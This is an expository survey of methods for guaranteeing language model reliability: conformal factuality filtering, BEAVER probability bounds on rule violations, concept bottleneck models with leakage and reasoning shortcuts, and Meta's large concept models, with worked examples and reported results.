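*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a system that removes doubtful claims from a long answer, since withholding the whole answer would also discard the true ones. In the experiments, GPT-4 wrote an answer, split it into separate claims, and wrote five more answers to the same question. The system scored each claim by how many of those five answers agreed with it, dropped the claims that scored too low, and had GPT-4 merge the rest into a new answer.

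Calibration determines how much support a claim needs to be kept. Suppose an answer has four claims with support 5, 4, 3 and 1, and a person finds that only the claim with support 3 is false. To remove it, the system must require support of at least 4, which also removes the true claim with support 1. The answer's score is therefore 4. The developer scores 99 labelled answers this way and uses the 90th smallest score as the requirement for new answers. By the argument above, this requirement has at least a 90% probability of removing every false claim from a new answer.

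Mohri and Hashimoto labelled GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets. The table shows how often the whole answer was correct before and after the removal.

| Dataset | Wholly correct before | Wholly correct after | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short biographies | 25–30% | about 80% | about half |
| Questions put to Google | 78% | 93% | about a quarter |
| Mathematics problems | 75% | about 90% | about 10% |

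The shortened answers are often still useful. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the system removed his date of birth and a claim about award nominations but kept the details about his newspaper, books and teaching. For the high jumper Luis Guillermo Rivera, it removed every claim and recommended using a search engine.

In one mathematics problem, GPT-4 had to calculate $i^5 + i^{-25} + i^{45}$, where $i^2 = -1$. It wrongly gave $i^{-25}$ as $i$ and answered $3i$ instead of $i$. The system removed that step and returned $i + i^{-25} + i$, which is correct but leaves the user to finish the problem.

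Empty answers count as correct, which can make a guarantee sound better than it is. If a system returns 30 empty answers out of 100 and 10 of the others contain an error, it meets a 10% error target, but about 14% of its non-empty answers contain an error. In the biography experiment, most answers lost about half their claims and few lost all of them, so this was not the main effect.

The guarantee also assumes that GPT-4, which merges the surviving claims, adds no new ones. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing users the list of surviving claims next to the merged text.

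### When one step supports another

In a biography, each claim is true or false by itself, but a step in a derivation usually relies on earlier ones. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, show what goes wrong when a system ignores this. In one problem, the points $(2,-5)$, $(p,-14)$, $(p+2,-17)$ and $(13,q)$ lie on a line, and the task is to find $p+q$. The model's solution begins:

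1. The slope is $\frac{-17-(-14)}{(p+2)-p} = -\frac{3}{2}$.
2. The slope is also $\frac{-14-(-5)}{p-2} = \frac{-9}{p-2}$.
3. Setting these equal gives $-\frac{3}{2} = \frac{-9}{p-2}$.

It correctly finds $p = 8$ but gets $q$ wrong, giving $-16.5$ instead of $-21.5$. Mohri and Hashimoto's method removed the wrong value of $q$ and the wrong total. It also removed step 2, which was true but had little support, and kept step 3. Every remaining claim was true, but a reader could no longer see what "these" referred to or where the second fraction came from.

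Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore also require an answer to be coherently factual, meaning that each claim follows from the question, accepted background knowledge and the claims before it. To enforce this, GPT-4o draws a dependency graph, with an arrow from each claim to every claim that uses it. When the system removes a claim, it also removes every claim that depends on it, directly or indirectly, so a stricter threshold leaves a smaller but still connected piece of the derivation. The score for each calibration problem is how strict the threshold must be for the remaining piece to be coherently factual. The developer then picks the threshold by the same counting argument as before.

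On GPT-4's solutions to the mathematics problems, the method made 90% of the outputs coherently factual while keeping close to 80% of the claims. At that setting, 64% of the error-free outputs included the right final answer, the same share as with Mohri and Hashimoto's method. A user would therefore get an error-free derivation that reaches the right answer on roughly 58% of problems ($0.9 \times 0.64$).

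When asked to fill the gaps in solutions the filter had shortened, GPT reduced its error rate from 28% to 10.9%. With solutions shortened claim by claim, the rate fell only to 16.6%. However, the conformal guarantee covers only the shortened solutions, not the completed ones.

The guarantee holds even with a bad graph if people judge the actual pieces that the system might return. Badly chosen pieces would fail more often, so calibration would set a stricter threshold. Because judging every piece takes a lot of work, Rubin-Toles and colleagues also used a quicker procedure, in which annotators judged each claim on the assumption that the claims supporting it were true. This procedure does depend on the graph, which identifies the supporting claims. Checked against direct judgments, the resulting thresholds met their targets on the mathematics problems but were somewhat off on a second set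 of reasoning problems, possibly because some graphs were wrong. GPT-4o also struggled to draw graphs for long solutions with many claims, which is a serious limitation for reasoning models that write thousands of tokens.

### A set of answers with valid traces

*Quantifying and Understanding Uncertainty in Large Reasoning Models* (Li, Zhao and Huai, 2026) presents a conformal method for reasoning models. The method returns a set of traces with their answers. It guarantees that, with a probability the user chooses, at least one member of the set has both the right answer and a valid trace.

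The system samples up to 16 responses and keeps those whose average probability per token is high enough. It stops early once the best response is probable enough and the model is confident enough in that response's answer, given its trace. To calibrate these three cut-offs, the researchers tried many combinations on 1,500 labelled examples and kept only those for which a statistical test showed a failure rate below the target. If no combination passes, the system abstains.

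Li and colleagues' theorem adds a second probability to the guarantee, which addresses a weakness of ordinary conformal prediction. The 90% in the first example is an average over all the sets of 99 calibration cases that the developer might have drawn. If the cases are independent, the true success rate of any one threshold varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about three percentage points, so an unlucky developer could be using a threshold that works only 85% of the time. The theorem instead gives a confidence level, such as 80%, that the chosen cut-offs meet the target on future questions. In a test at the 80% level, the cut-offs met the target in 87.5% of trials.

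The tests covered only questions about images, with error targets of 30%, 40% and 50%, and the observed failure rates stayed below all three. On arithmetic questions about pictures of simple objects, a model called LMM-R1 needed an average of 2.76 responses per question at the 40% target, compared with 5.00 under an earlier method. On school science questions, the sets in one experiment averaged about six responses.

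These are weak guarantees for someone who needs a single answer. At the 40% target, up to two in five questions may have no acceptable response in the set. Even when the set contains an acceptable response, the user still has to identify it. The guarantee also depends on the function that decides whether a trace is valid, so a lenient function would make the guarantee easier to satisfy but less informative. *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (2026) reports success at stricter levels, from 75% to 95%, for two targets it calls no-false and no-miss coverage.

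### What an average can hide

Suppose 80% of users' questions are easy and 20% are hard. A system that is right on 99% of the easy questions and 54% of the hard ones is right on 90% overall ($0.8 \times 0.99 + 0.2 \times 0.54 = 0.90$). It satisfies a 90% conformal guarantee, but a user with a hard question gets a correct answer only slightly more than half the time.

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) calibrated Mohri and Hashimoto's method on questions about inventions and landmarks together. The method reached its target for the two topics combined, but only an adaptive version came close to the target for each topic separately.

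If the developer can identify the hard questions in advance, she can calibrate on them separately, and the 90% guarantee will then apply to hard questions as a group. She could divide them further by subject, language or type of user, but each group needs its own labelled cases, at least nine for a 10% error target. A single new question has no labelled cases, so conformal prediction alone can't give a user a useful guarantee about that question.

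The average success rate also depends on which questions users ask. If hard questions rise from 20% of the total to 60%, the success rate falls from 90% to 72%, even if the system is unchanged. The guarantee no longer holds because the new questions are not exchangeable with the old ones. The developer would have to label some recent answers to detect this, since the system's output would not show it. Updating the model can also void the guarantee, because the old model's scores may not match the new model's errors. Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge that a drastic change in the inputs could void their guarantee, and they point to extensions of conformal prediction that can handle some kinds of change.

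Finally, conformal prediction guarantees that people would label an answer correct. If the labellers overlook an error in five of every hundred answers, a system with a 90% guarantee may be fully correct only 85% of the time. Mohri and Hashimoto found so many errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier research that they labelled the answers themselves. They also had to decide how to label matters of opinion, and counted them as correct. Derivations are even harder to judge, because a step that is obvious to a mathematician may look like a gap to a student.

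### Bounds for a single prompt

A different kind of probability guarantee applies to a single prompt. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes bounds on the probability that a model's response to that prompt satisfies a given rule. This probability comes from the model's random sampling, so the bounds don't require calibration cases or assumptions about future users.

The program BEAVER multiplies the model's next-token probabilities along a response to get the probability of the whole response. In principle, it could list every response, check each one, and add up the probabilities of those that pass. There are far too many responses to list, so BEAVER begins with the most probable.

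In one of the paper's examples, a made-up model receives the request "Show me all files in the current directory, including hidden ones" and replies with a command. The rule forbids any response that contains `rm` (delete), `chmod` (change permissions) or the name of a password file. BEAVER's list starts with one entry, the empty beginning of a response, which has probability 100%. Running the model once divides this probability among the possible first tokens, including 60% for `ls`, 15% for `echo` and 12% for `rm`. BEAVER then takes the most probable entry. If the entry is unfinished, BEAVER runs the model again and divides the entry's probability among the possible next tokens. If it is complete, BEAVER checks it against the rule.

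After eight runs of the model, every entry still unresolved has a probability of 8% or less, which is the stopping point in this example:

| Response | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `ls -la` | 30% | allowed |
| `ls` | 18% | allowed |
| `echo ~` | 10% | allowed |
| `rm -rf /home` | 9% | forbidden |
| everything else | 33% | unresolved |

The allowed responses add up to 58%, and the total would be 91% if everything unresolved turned out to be allowed. The true probability of an allowed response therefore lies between 58% and 91%. These bounds are sound whenever the program stops, because dividing an entry never changes the total probability, so every possible response is either checked or covered by an unresolved entry.

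BEAVER's search order is also the most efficient for this purpose. To leave no unfinished entry above 8%, any program of this kind has to extend every beginning above 8%. BEAVER extends only those, because a longer sequence can't be more probable than its own beginning.

The example also shows that an output can satisfy such a rule and still be wrong. The rule allows both plain `ls` and `echo ~`, although neither does what the user asked. Plain `ls` does not list hidden files, and `echo ~` only prints the location of the user's home directory.

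### Which rules and lengths BEAVER can handle

The rule can be any program that reads a complete response and always gives the same verdict on the same text. Wadhwa and colleagues tested three such rules. The first looks for any of 3,294 real email addresses from a public collection, to detect leaks of private data. The second searches C and C++ code for known insecure patterns. The third is a trained classifier that rates how toxic a text is. With a classifier, the bounds are sound for the classifier's verdicts, but those verdicts may be wrong.

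The researchers tested BEAVER on five models with public weights and 4 to 70 billion parameters. They used 300 prompts for each rule and added instructions designed to provoke violations. They called a prompt risky if the probability of an acceptable response was below 90%. For comparison, they used a program that sampled whole responses and added up the probabilities of the distinct ones. BEAVER identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as the sampling program, with fewer runs of the model. Checking a prompt took about two minutes.

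The bounds were often too wide to show whether a prompt was risky or safe. For the smallest model, BEAVER classified 103 of the 300 code prompts as risky and 54 as safe, but could not classify the other 143. To cover untested prompts, the researchers had to return to statistics. They drew the 300 prompts at random from a larger collection and concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the email prompts in that collection were risky for each model. This conclusion again covers only prompts from the same source.

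The search works only for short outputs. Wadhwa and colleagues capped responses at 16 tokens for the email addresses and 32 for code and toxicity, while a reasoning trace often runs to thousands. If the most probable token at each position has a probability of 99%, the probability of the most probable beginning falls below 0.1% after about 690 tokens. BEAVER stopped at that level in the code and toxicity tests. If every response were longer than 690 tokens, the program would stop before completing any of them, and its bounds would be 0% and 100%.

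BEAVER also needs the model's token probabilities, so outsiders can't use it on models they can reach only through a company's interface. The published bounds apply to sampling at temperature 1. A company that can check every response against the rule before a user sees it can block violations, so it has less need to know how often they would occur. The bounds matter more for models with public weights, because anyone who downloads such a model can remove the check.

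For reasoning models, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled a trace, held it fixed, and computed bounds for the short answer that followed. They did this with 50 traces for each of ten prompts per rule. In the code test, among traces whose draft code passed the security check, the answer was still risky for 11 of 49 from a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and 80 of 164 from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. In the cases they inspected, the draft stopped just before the insecure line, which the answer then included.

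## Concept bottleneck models and what their structure ensures

BEAVER computes how likely a finished model is to break a rule. A designer can also restrict a model's structure to guarantee some properties of every output. Concept bottleneck models do this by predicting human-named concepts from the input, then predicting the label from those concepts alone.

### Birds and knee X-rays

Early versions of the idea predate the name, but ordinary neural networks had overtaken them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) showed in *Concept Bottleneck Models* that the design could again compete on accuracy. One task was to identify 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The other was to grade arthritis on a four-level scale in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten clinical findings such as bone spurs.

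They trained the two stages in several ways. In independent training, the second stage learns from the true concept values. In joint training, both stages learn together, and a weight $\lambda$ sets how much the concept labels count compared with the final label. The joint model identified 80.1% of the birds correctly, compared with 82.5% for an ordinary network and 76.0% for the independent model. On the X-rays, the joint model's typical error was 0.418 of a grade, slightly lower than the ordinary network's 0.441. The bottleneck models predicted about 97% of the individual bird attributes correctly.

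When a person corrects a predicted concept, researchers call it an intervention. Correcting two of the ten findings reduced the typical X-ray error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Interventions also helped with the birds, though a large gain required correcting several groups of attributes. The corrections came from the dataset's labels, which stood in for an expert who makes no mistakes. Koh and colleagues had also simplified the bird labels by giving every photograph of a species the same attributes, chosen by majority vote, so a crow was labeled black-winged even if the one in the photograph was not.

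Later work confirms that the design need not reduce accuracy much. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) reports accuracies of 77.6% for a bottleneck model and 77.4% for an ordinary network on the birds, and 91.1% and 91.6% on a set of animal photographs.

Concept labels are expensive, so some newer systems do without them. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a common approach in which a language model lists useful concepts and a second model scores how well an image matches each one. A concept layer could also go inside a language model, which would then predict each token from named properties of the text so far.

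### What follows from the structure

In a concept bottleneck model, the label depends on the input only through the predicted concept values. Two inputs with the same predicted values therefore always get the same label. The model's structure guarantees this for every input, so it needs no testing. A written chain of thought gives no such guarantee, because the answer can depend on things the chain leaves out. The guarantee no longer holds if the designer adds a side channel from the input to the label, as some do when their list of concepts is incomplete.

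The structure also makes the second stage easier to check. Ten yes-or-no concepts have only 1,024 possible combinations, so a program can run the second stage on all of them and compare the results with a specification.

But none of this makes the label correct. That requires three further premises:

1. Each value means what its name says.
2. The values are right for this input.
3. The rule from concepts to label is right.

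If $c$ stands for the true concepts, the first two premises imply $g(x) = c$ and the third implies $f(c) = y$, so $f(g(x)) = y$ and the label is correct. The model's structure does not ensure that any of the three premises holds.

### How one score can carry two attributes

Suppose a model has to tell cormorants from hawks. Both have hooked beaks, but only cormorants have webbed feet. The list of concepts includes "hooked beak" but not "webbed feet". The first stage learns to give "hooked beak" a score of 0.89 for cormorants and 0.81 for hawks, and the second stage answers "cormorant" if the score is above 0.85.

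Every label is right, and so is every concept, because both scores are well above 0.5 and all the birds have hooked beaks. Someone who reads the explanation would conclude that the model relied on the beak, but it used the beak's score to pass on information about the feet, which is called leakage. If an expert confirms that a hawk's beak is hooked and sets the score to 1, the model changes its correct answer to "cormorant". Doing this for every bird in an equal mix of the two species would reduce accuracy from 100% to 50%.

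Almudévar and colleagues argue that concept bottleneck models never had a real bottleneck. Training optimises each concept value to contain enough information to predict its concept, but doesn't penalise any extra information. In the worst case, a single value could encode the whole image. The label would still depend on the input only through the concept values, but this would no longer restrict which information from the image could affect the label.

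Training for the right label rewards leakage in the first stage whenever the named concepts are not enough to predict the label. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so the model may encode information about spread in the score for the tumour's appearance. They found more leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons when they removed a large share of the concepts. Leakage also tended to increase when $\lambda$ was small or when the second stage was too simple to represent the true rule.

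Language models with a concept layer would probably be subject to the same pressure. Properties such as "about sport" or "polite" do little to narrow down the next word, so a model that predicted it well from a list of them would need information beyond those properties.

### Measuring leakage

A concept bottleneck model can have perfect accuracy despite leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of coloured shapes, and both predicted every concept and label correctly. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model still predicted every label correctly, but the other's label accuracy fell to about 33%.

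Information theory offers a more direct measure. The entropy $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label, which is one bit when two labels are equally likely. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information that the predicted concepts $\hat c$ give about the label beyond what the true concepts $c$ give:

$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c)$$

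A hooked beak leaves one bit of uncertainty about whether a bird is a cormorant or a hawk. The score removes that uncertainty, so the leakage is one bit.

Parisini and colleagues use a score for each concept $i$ that runs from 0 to 1:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here $I(a,b)$ is the amount by which knowing $a$ reduces the uncertainty about $b$. Knowing the beak score removes all the uncertainty about the species and knowing the true beak concept removes none, so the result is 1. A companion score measures how much extra information each predicted concept carries about the others. On eight datasets, the CTL score was correlated with how badly models responded to corrected concepts. But the CTL score compares amounts of information rather than what the information is about, so a value that loses some information about the beak and gains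 an equal amount about the feet could score 0.

Neither measure can prove that a model does not leak. Makonnen and colleagues estimate theirs by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together. If a classifier fails to find the hidden information, the estimate will be too low. Some of their estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. They also tested the measure mainly on synthetic data.

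### Swapping concept detectors between models

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, test for leakage by training several models separately on the same list of concepts, then connecting the first stage of one to the second stage of another. The combination should work if "hooked beak" means the same thing in both models, and fail if each has learned its own private code.

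On the bird photographs, with full weight on the concept labels, five jointly trained models averaged 70.7% with their own second stages and 70.2% after swapping them. The researchers then reduced the concept-label weight in a synthetic task with ten concepts and five possible labels.

| Weight on concept labels | Accuracy with own second stage | Accuracy after swapping | Concepts right |
|---|---|---|---|
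| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

At the lowest weight, the models labelled almost every image correctly, although their concept values were only about as accurate as coin flips. Swapped pairs were about as accurate as random guessing among five labels. Training each first stage with five second stages at once, each given a random subset of the concepts, raised accuracy after swapping from 26.1% to 48.6% at a weight of 0.1.

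Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because separately trained models can learn the same mistake. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez note that if wings always appear against a blue background in the training photographs, a detector may learn to use the background as evidence of wings. Every detector trained on those photographs could learn this, and swapping them would then change nothing.

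### Binary concepts and information penalties

The simplest remedy is to round each score to yes or no before passing it to the second stage. Scores of 0.81 and 0.89 both become "yes", so the model can no longer distinguish cormorants from hawks.

Researchers disagree about whether rounding removes leakage entirely. Parisini and colleagues say that models with binary concepts and independent training have no leakage by definition. Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work in which binary concepts still leaked, though less. Both can be true, because leakage depends on the training as well as the rounding. A set of 112 yes-or-no values can carry 112 bits, and eight bits are enough to identify one of 200 species, so jointly trained stages could use the values to encode the species in a way unrelated to the concepts' meanings. In independent training, the first stage is trained without the species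 labels and the second without the first stage's output, so the two cannot learn a shared code.

Almudévar and colleagues instead give each yes-or-no concept two target values, 3 for present and −3 for absent, and penalise the first stage for deviating from the correct one. The penalty would push both cormorants and hawks towards 3 on "hooked beak". To measure how much extra information remained, the researchers left some attributes out of the concept list and estimated what share of the uncertainty about those attributes the model's internal values removed, beyond what the listed concepts explained. The table reports this as "leakage". The binary model extends the rounding approach by predicting the concepts one after another.

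| Dataset | Standard bottleneck: accuracy | Leakage | Binary: accuracy | Strong penalty: accuracy | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (synthetic task) | 99.9% | 28.1% | 24.2% | 24.9% | 0% |
| Shapes3D (synthetic task) | 100% | 18.1% | 29.7% | 30.1% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 73.8% | 18.5% | 68.9% | 70.5% | 17.6% |
| Birds | 77.6% | 3.8% | 75.5% | 73.5% | 2.4% |
| Animals | 91.1% | 1.4% | 89.9% | 88.7% | 0.7% |

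In the two synthetic tasks, the label was the shape of an object, and the listed concepts gave little information about it. The standard model's near-perfect accuracy therefore came from leakage, and both remedies removed most of that leakage. On the photographs, the remedies lowered accuracy by one to five percentage points. The penalty did not eliminate leakage there, and hardly reduced it on CIFAR-10.

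Developers can estimate this loss of accuracy before building a bottleneck model by training a classifier on the true concept values, as Parisini and colleagues recommend. With a reduced list of bird attributes, such a classifier reached only 83.6% accuracy, compared with 100% for the full list. If a bottleneck model does clearly better than a well-trained classifier of this kind, the extra accuracy must come from something other than the named concepts. For example, concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a whole vector, kept essentially the same accuracy on the birds when researchers removed up to 90% of the concepts.

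### Right labels from wrong concepts

A concept can also be wrong even when its score contains no hidden information. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) discuss a self-driving car with a fixed rule to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The car learns the two concepts only from examples of when to stop. It may learn to report "red light" whenever it sees either one and never report a pedestrian. It will still stop every time it should. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut, in which a model gets the right labels from concepts with the wrong meaning.

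The mistake becomes dangerous when the rule changes. Suppose a new rule lets the car drive on in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. If a person is on the road during an emergency, the car reports a red light and no pedestrian, and drives on. A formal proof that the car follows its rule would not prevent this, because the proof covers only the value named "pedestrian", not whether that value matches what is on the road.

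Shortcuts can be very common. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which a model sees two handwritten digits and must determine whether their sum is odd. Suppose the same network reads each image separately and assigns it a digit. The answer is always right if the network reads even digits as even and odd digits as odd, for example by reading every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, or if it reads every even digit as odd and every odd digit as even. In either case, each of the ten digits has five possible readings, so there are $2 \times 5^{10} = 19{,}531{,}250$ ways to read the digits that always give the right answer, and only one of them is the intended one.

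### When the data determine the concepts

A model that learns the rule as well as the concepts has more ways to fit the training data and still fail on other inputs. In one of Bortolotti and colleagues' examples, the training pairs never have an even digit followed by an odd one. A model can then encode even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, and subtract the second value from the first. This correctly gives 1 for odd–even pairs and 0 for the other training pairs, but it gives −1 for the missing pairs, which is wrong.

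Bortolotti and colleagues count the shortcuts. Let $\alpha$ be a way of assigning predicted concepts to the true concepts $g$, let $\beta$ be a rule from concepts to labels, and let $\beta^*$ be the true rule. The number of shortcuts is

$$\#\{(\alpha,\beta) : \beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta^*(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in training}\} \;-\; \#\{\text{intended pairs}\}$$

A pair of learned concepts and a learned rule counts as intended if it differs from the truth only by reordering or renaming the concepts, with a rule that undoes the change. The formula covers only deterministic maps, but the paper proves that this count also determines whether shortcuts with randomness exist. If no shortcuts exist, then under suitable assumptions a model that fits the data perfectly must have the intended concepts and rule. Someone may still have to match the learned concepts to the true ones.

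The count can reach zero if the digit task is changed. Suppose the label is the sum itself and the training data include pairs of identical digits. If the network reads a 3 as $a$, the pair 3 and 3 requires $a + a = 6$, so $a$ must be 3. The same argument works for every digit. But if 3 and 5 only appeared together, the network could swap them, because the sum would still be 8. Marconato and colleagues list four factors that determine whether shortcuts are possible: the rule, the coverage of the training data, the functions the network can learn, and the quantity that training minimises.

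The identification theorem assumes that the input always determines the true concepts, which is false when, for example, a photograph doesn't show the bird's feet. It also assumes a model that fits the whole distribution perfectly, but real training produces only an approximate fit to a finite sample. In Bortolotti and colleagues' experiments, existing methods often failed to meet the conditions, even with several remedies combined.

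Koh and colleagues labelled the concepts directly, which is the most obvious way to rule out shortcuts. The labelled examples tie each concept's values to its name, but the values can still be wrong on new inputs.

### Ten concepts at 97%

Suppose the values mean what they should, the rule is right, and a label needs ten concepts, each 97% accurate. Each concept is wrong on 3% of inputs, so at least one of them is wrong on at most $10 \times 3\% = 30\%$. The label is therefore right at least 70% of the time. With concept error rates $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_k$, the general bound is

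$$P(\text{label right}) \ge 1 - (\varepsilon_1 + \cdots + \varepsilon_k)$$

This holds however the errors are related. If they were independent, all ten concepts would be right about 74% of the time ($0.97^{10}$). If they always occurred on the same inputs, the figure would be 97%. The minimum of 70% applies when no two errors occur on the same input. To ensure that the label is right 99% of the time, the concepts would have to be 99.9% accurate on average.

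For the 112 bird attributes, the error rates add up to about 347%, so the bound is uninformative. The joint model still identified 80.1% of the birds, because one wrong attribute often doesn't change the predicted species and errors may cluster in the same photographs. But 80.1% is a measured success rate for the whole model and does not follow from its structure.

Average concept accuracy can also be misleading. If only 3% of birds have a certain attribute, a detector that always outputs "absent" is 97% accurate. On the bird photographs, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez found that concept predictions were 95.7% accurate overall, but only about 91% accurate when photographs with and without each attribute were given equal weight. Individual cases can be much worse. For one photograph of a groove-billed ani, five detectors put the probability of grey legs at 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99,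 and the model misidentified the bird as a shiny cowbird.

These error rates also hold only for inputs like those in the test. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds of each species onto their own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The concept error was about 7%. At that rate, we could be sure only that a model gets ten concepts all right on at least 30% of images. The joint bottleneck model still did better than an ordinary network, misidentifying 48.2% of the birds compared with 62.7%.

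If a person checks all ten values for a particular case and is right about each, the label is correct whenever the rule is. This guarantee is stronger than the bound above. It could be practical for the knee X-rays, because radiologists already use the same findings to assign the grade. If a table defined the grade for every combination of findings, a program could check the second stage against every entry. But the person would then be doing the first stage's work, and she could look up the grade in the table without the model.

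## Large concept models, which predict sentences as vectors

The concepts in a large concept model are sentence vectors, not named concepts that a person could read and correct. Meta introduced the design as a proof of concept. In *Large Concept Models*, Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024) argue that people plan a talk as a sequence of ideas before choosing the words, and that a model with an explicit level for ideas should write more coherent long texts.

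### From text to vectors and back

A program first splits the text into sentences and breaks up any longer than 200 characters. SONAR, an existing encoder and decoder, converts between sentences and vectors of 1,024 numbers. Meta trained only the concept model, a transformer that predicts the next vector.

Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (2023), in *SONAR*, trained the encoder and decoder together, mainly on translation. An ordinary translation decoder has access to every word of the original sentence, but SONAR's decoder receives only a single vector, so it has to guess anything the vector leaves out. Part of the training also moved the vectors of a sentence and its translation closer together.

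### Regression, diffusion and quantised vectors

An ordinary language model assigns a probability to every token in a finite vocabulary, but a large concept model has no finite list of sentence vectors to choose from. Barrault and colleagues tried three solutions to this problem.

The simplest is regression, which trains the model to minimise the squared distance between its prediction and the actual next vector. Suppose a text continues with sentence $a$ with probability $p$ and otherwise with sentence $b$. The average penalty for predicting $x$ is

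$$p\,\|x-a\|^2 + (1-p)\,\|x-b\|^2$$

which is smallest at $x = pa + (1-p)b$. The best prediction is therefore a blend of the two vectors, and the blend may not correspond to any sensible sentence.

A diffusion model starts from a random vector and removes the noise in several steps, guided by the earlier sentences. Different starting noise can lead to different sentences, so the model can pick one continuation instead of averaging several. The quantised version approximates each vector as a sum of 64 entries, each from its own list of 8,192, which gives the model finite lists to choose from.

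*Distillation of Meta's Large Concept Models Paper*, a summary by an outside reader, includes Meta's results for 1.6-billion-parameter models trained to follow instructions. ROUGE-L measures overlap with a reference text.

| Model | Coherence (0 to 1) | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.482 | 23.69 |
| Quantised | 0.847 | 30.87 |
| Diffusion, one network | 0.968 | 33.40 |
| Diffusion, two networks | 0.938 | 33.64 |
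| Ordinary language model | 0.984 | 34.88 |

The ordinary model, a Llama design of the same size, did best on both measures. Meta then scaled up the two-network version to 7 billion parameters, trained it on about 2.7 trillion tokens and tested it on summarising texts and expanding summaries. When asked to shorten long documents to a tenth of their length, it scored 29.38 on ROUGE-L, compared with 42.85 for Llama-3.1-8B, 29.25 for Gemma-7B and 25.00 for Mistral-7B. The concept model scored higher than Llama-3.1-8B on whether a summary's content came from the source (0.623 against 0.486), but lowest of the four on capturing the main ideas.

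Meta focused on text generation and did not report results on general tests of knowledge and reasoning such as MMLU, so the published scores are weak evidence about whether the model reasons correctly.

### Long documents and many languages

The design has the advantage of shorter sequences. Meta's training text averaged about 19 tokens per sentence, so the concept model's sequences are roughly 19 times shorter than an ordinary model's. A standard transformer compares every position with every other, so this cuts the number of comparisons by a factor of about 360. The larger model's limit of 2,048 sentences corresponds to about 39,000 tokens.

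Encoding and decoding use up part of that saving. *SONAR-LLM* (Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a similar model needs less computation than an ordinary one only for texts of about 4,096 tokens or more. The calculation assumes 60 tokens per sentence, three times Meta's average, so the break-even point for Meta's text may be higher.

Predicting sentences instead of tokens also gives errors fewer chances to accumulate, but each prediction covers more text. If a token model gets 99.9% of tokens right and its errors are independent, it gets 98.1% of 19-token sentences entirely right. A concept model would have to get more than 98.1% of those sentences right to be more accurate.

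The other advantage is language coverage. SONAR handles text in 200 languages and speech input in 76, and the concept model isn't told which language a vector came from. Barrault and colleagues report that their model outperformed existing models of the same size in many languages without extra training. *Unified Vision–Language Modeling via Concept Space Alignment* extends this to images. After another encoder mapped images into SONAR's space, a concept model trained only on English text could interpret them.

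### A dosage limit from input to output

Suppose a medical report contains the sentence "She should not take more than 40 mg a day", and the system has to repeat this limit in a summary.

The splitting program would not split a sentence this short. If the sentence also listed several exceptions, it might exceed 200 characters, and the program could put the prohibition in one vector and an exception in another.

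The encoder then has to represent the whole sentence in 1,024 numbers, none of them reserved for doses or for "not". It might give two sentences almost the same vector when one says 40 mg and the other says 400 mg. Researchers can test this stage by encoding a sentence and then decoding it. Duquenne and colleagues did this with a long sentence about a professor of medicine. The names came back intact, but "chair" had become "chairman", "cautioned" had become "warned" and "early days" had become "early stages". These changes are harmless, but they show that the round trip does not preserve exact wording. When Barrault and colleagues set no limit on sentence length, they found that reconstruction was worst for sentences over 250 characters, so they capped the length.

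Next, the concept model predicts a vector for the summary's sentence. A regression model could blend the patient's limit with the usual adult limit. A diffusion model is more likely to produce one of the two, but it may be the wrong one. The decoder can't correct either error because it doesn't receive the report.

The decoder makes its own errors. It writes one token at a time, like any language model, and Duquenne and colleagues warn that it may supply information the vector does not contain. If the vector conveys that there is a daily limit but not that the limit is 40 mg, the decoder may write a common dose such as 20 mg, and the sentence will be just as fluent. An ordinary language model can copy the amount because the token "40" is in its input.

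Meta measured how easily decoding goes wrong by adding random noise to a sentence's vector and comparing the decoded text $\tilde w$ with the original $w$:

$$\text{fragility}(w) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\text{similarity}(w, \tilde w)\right]$$

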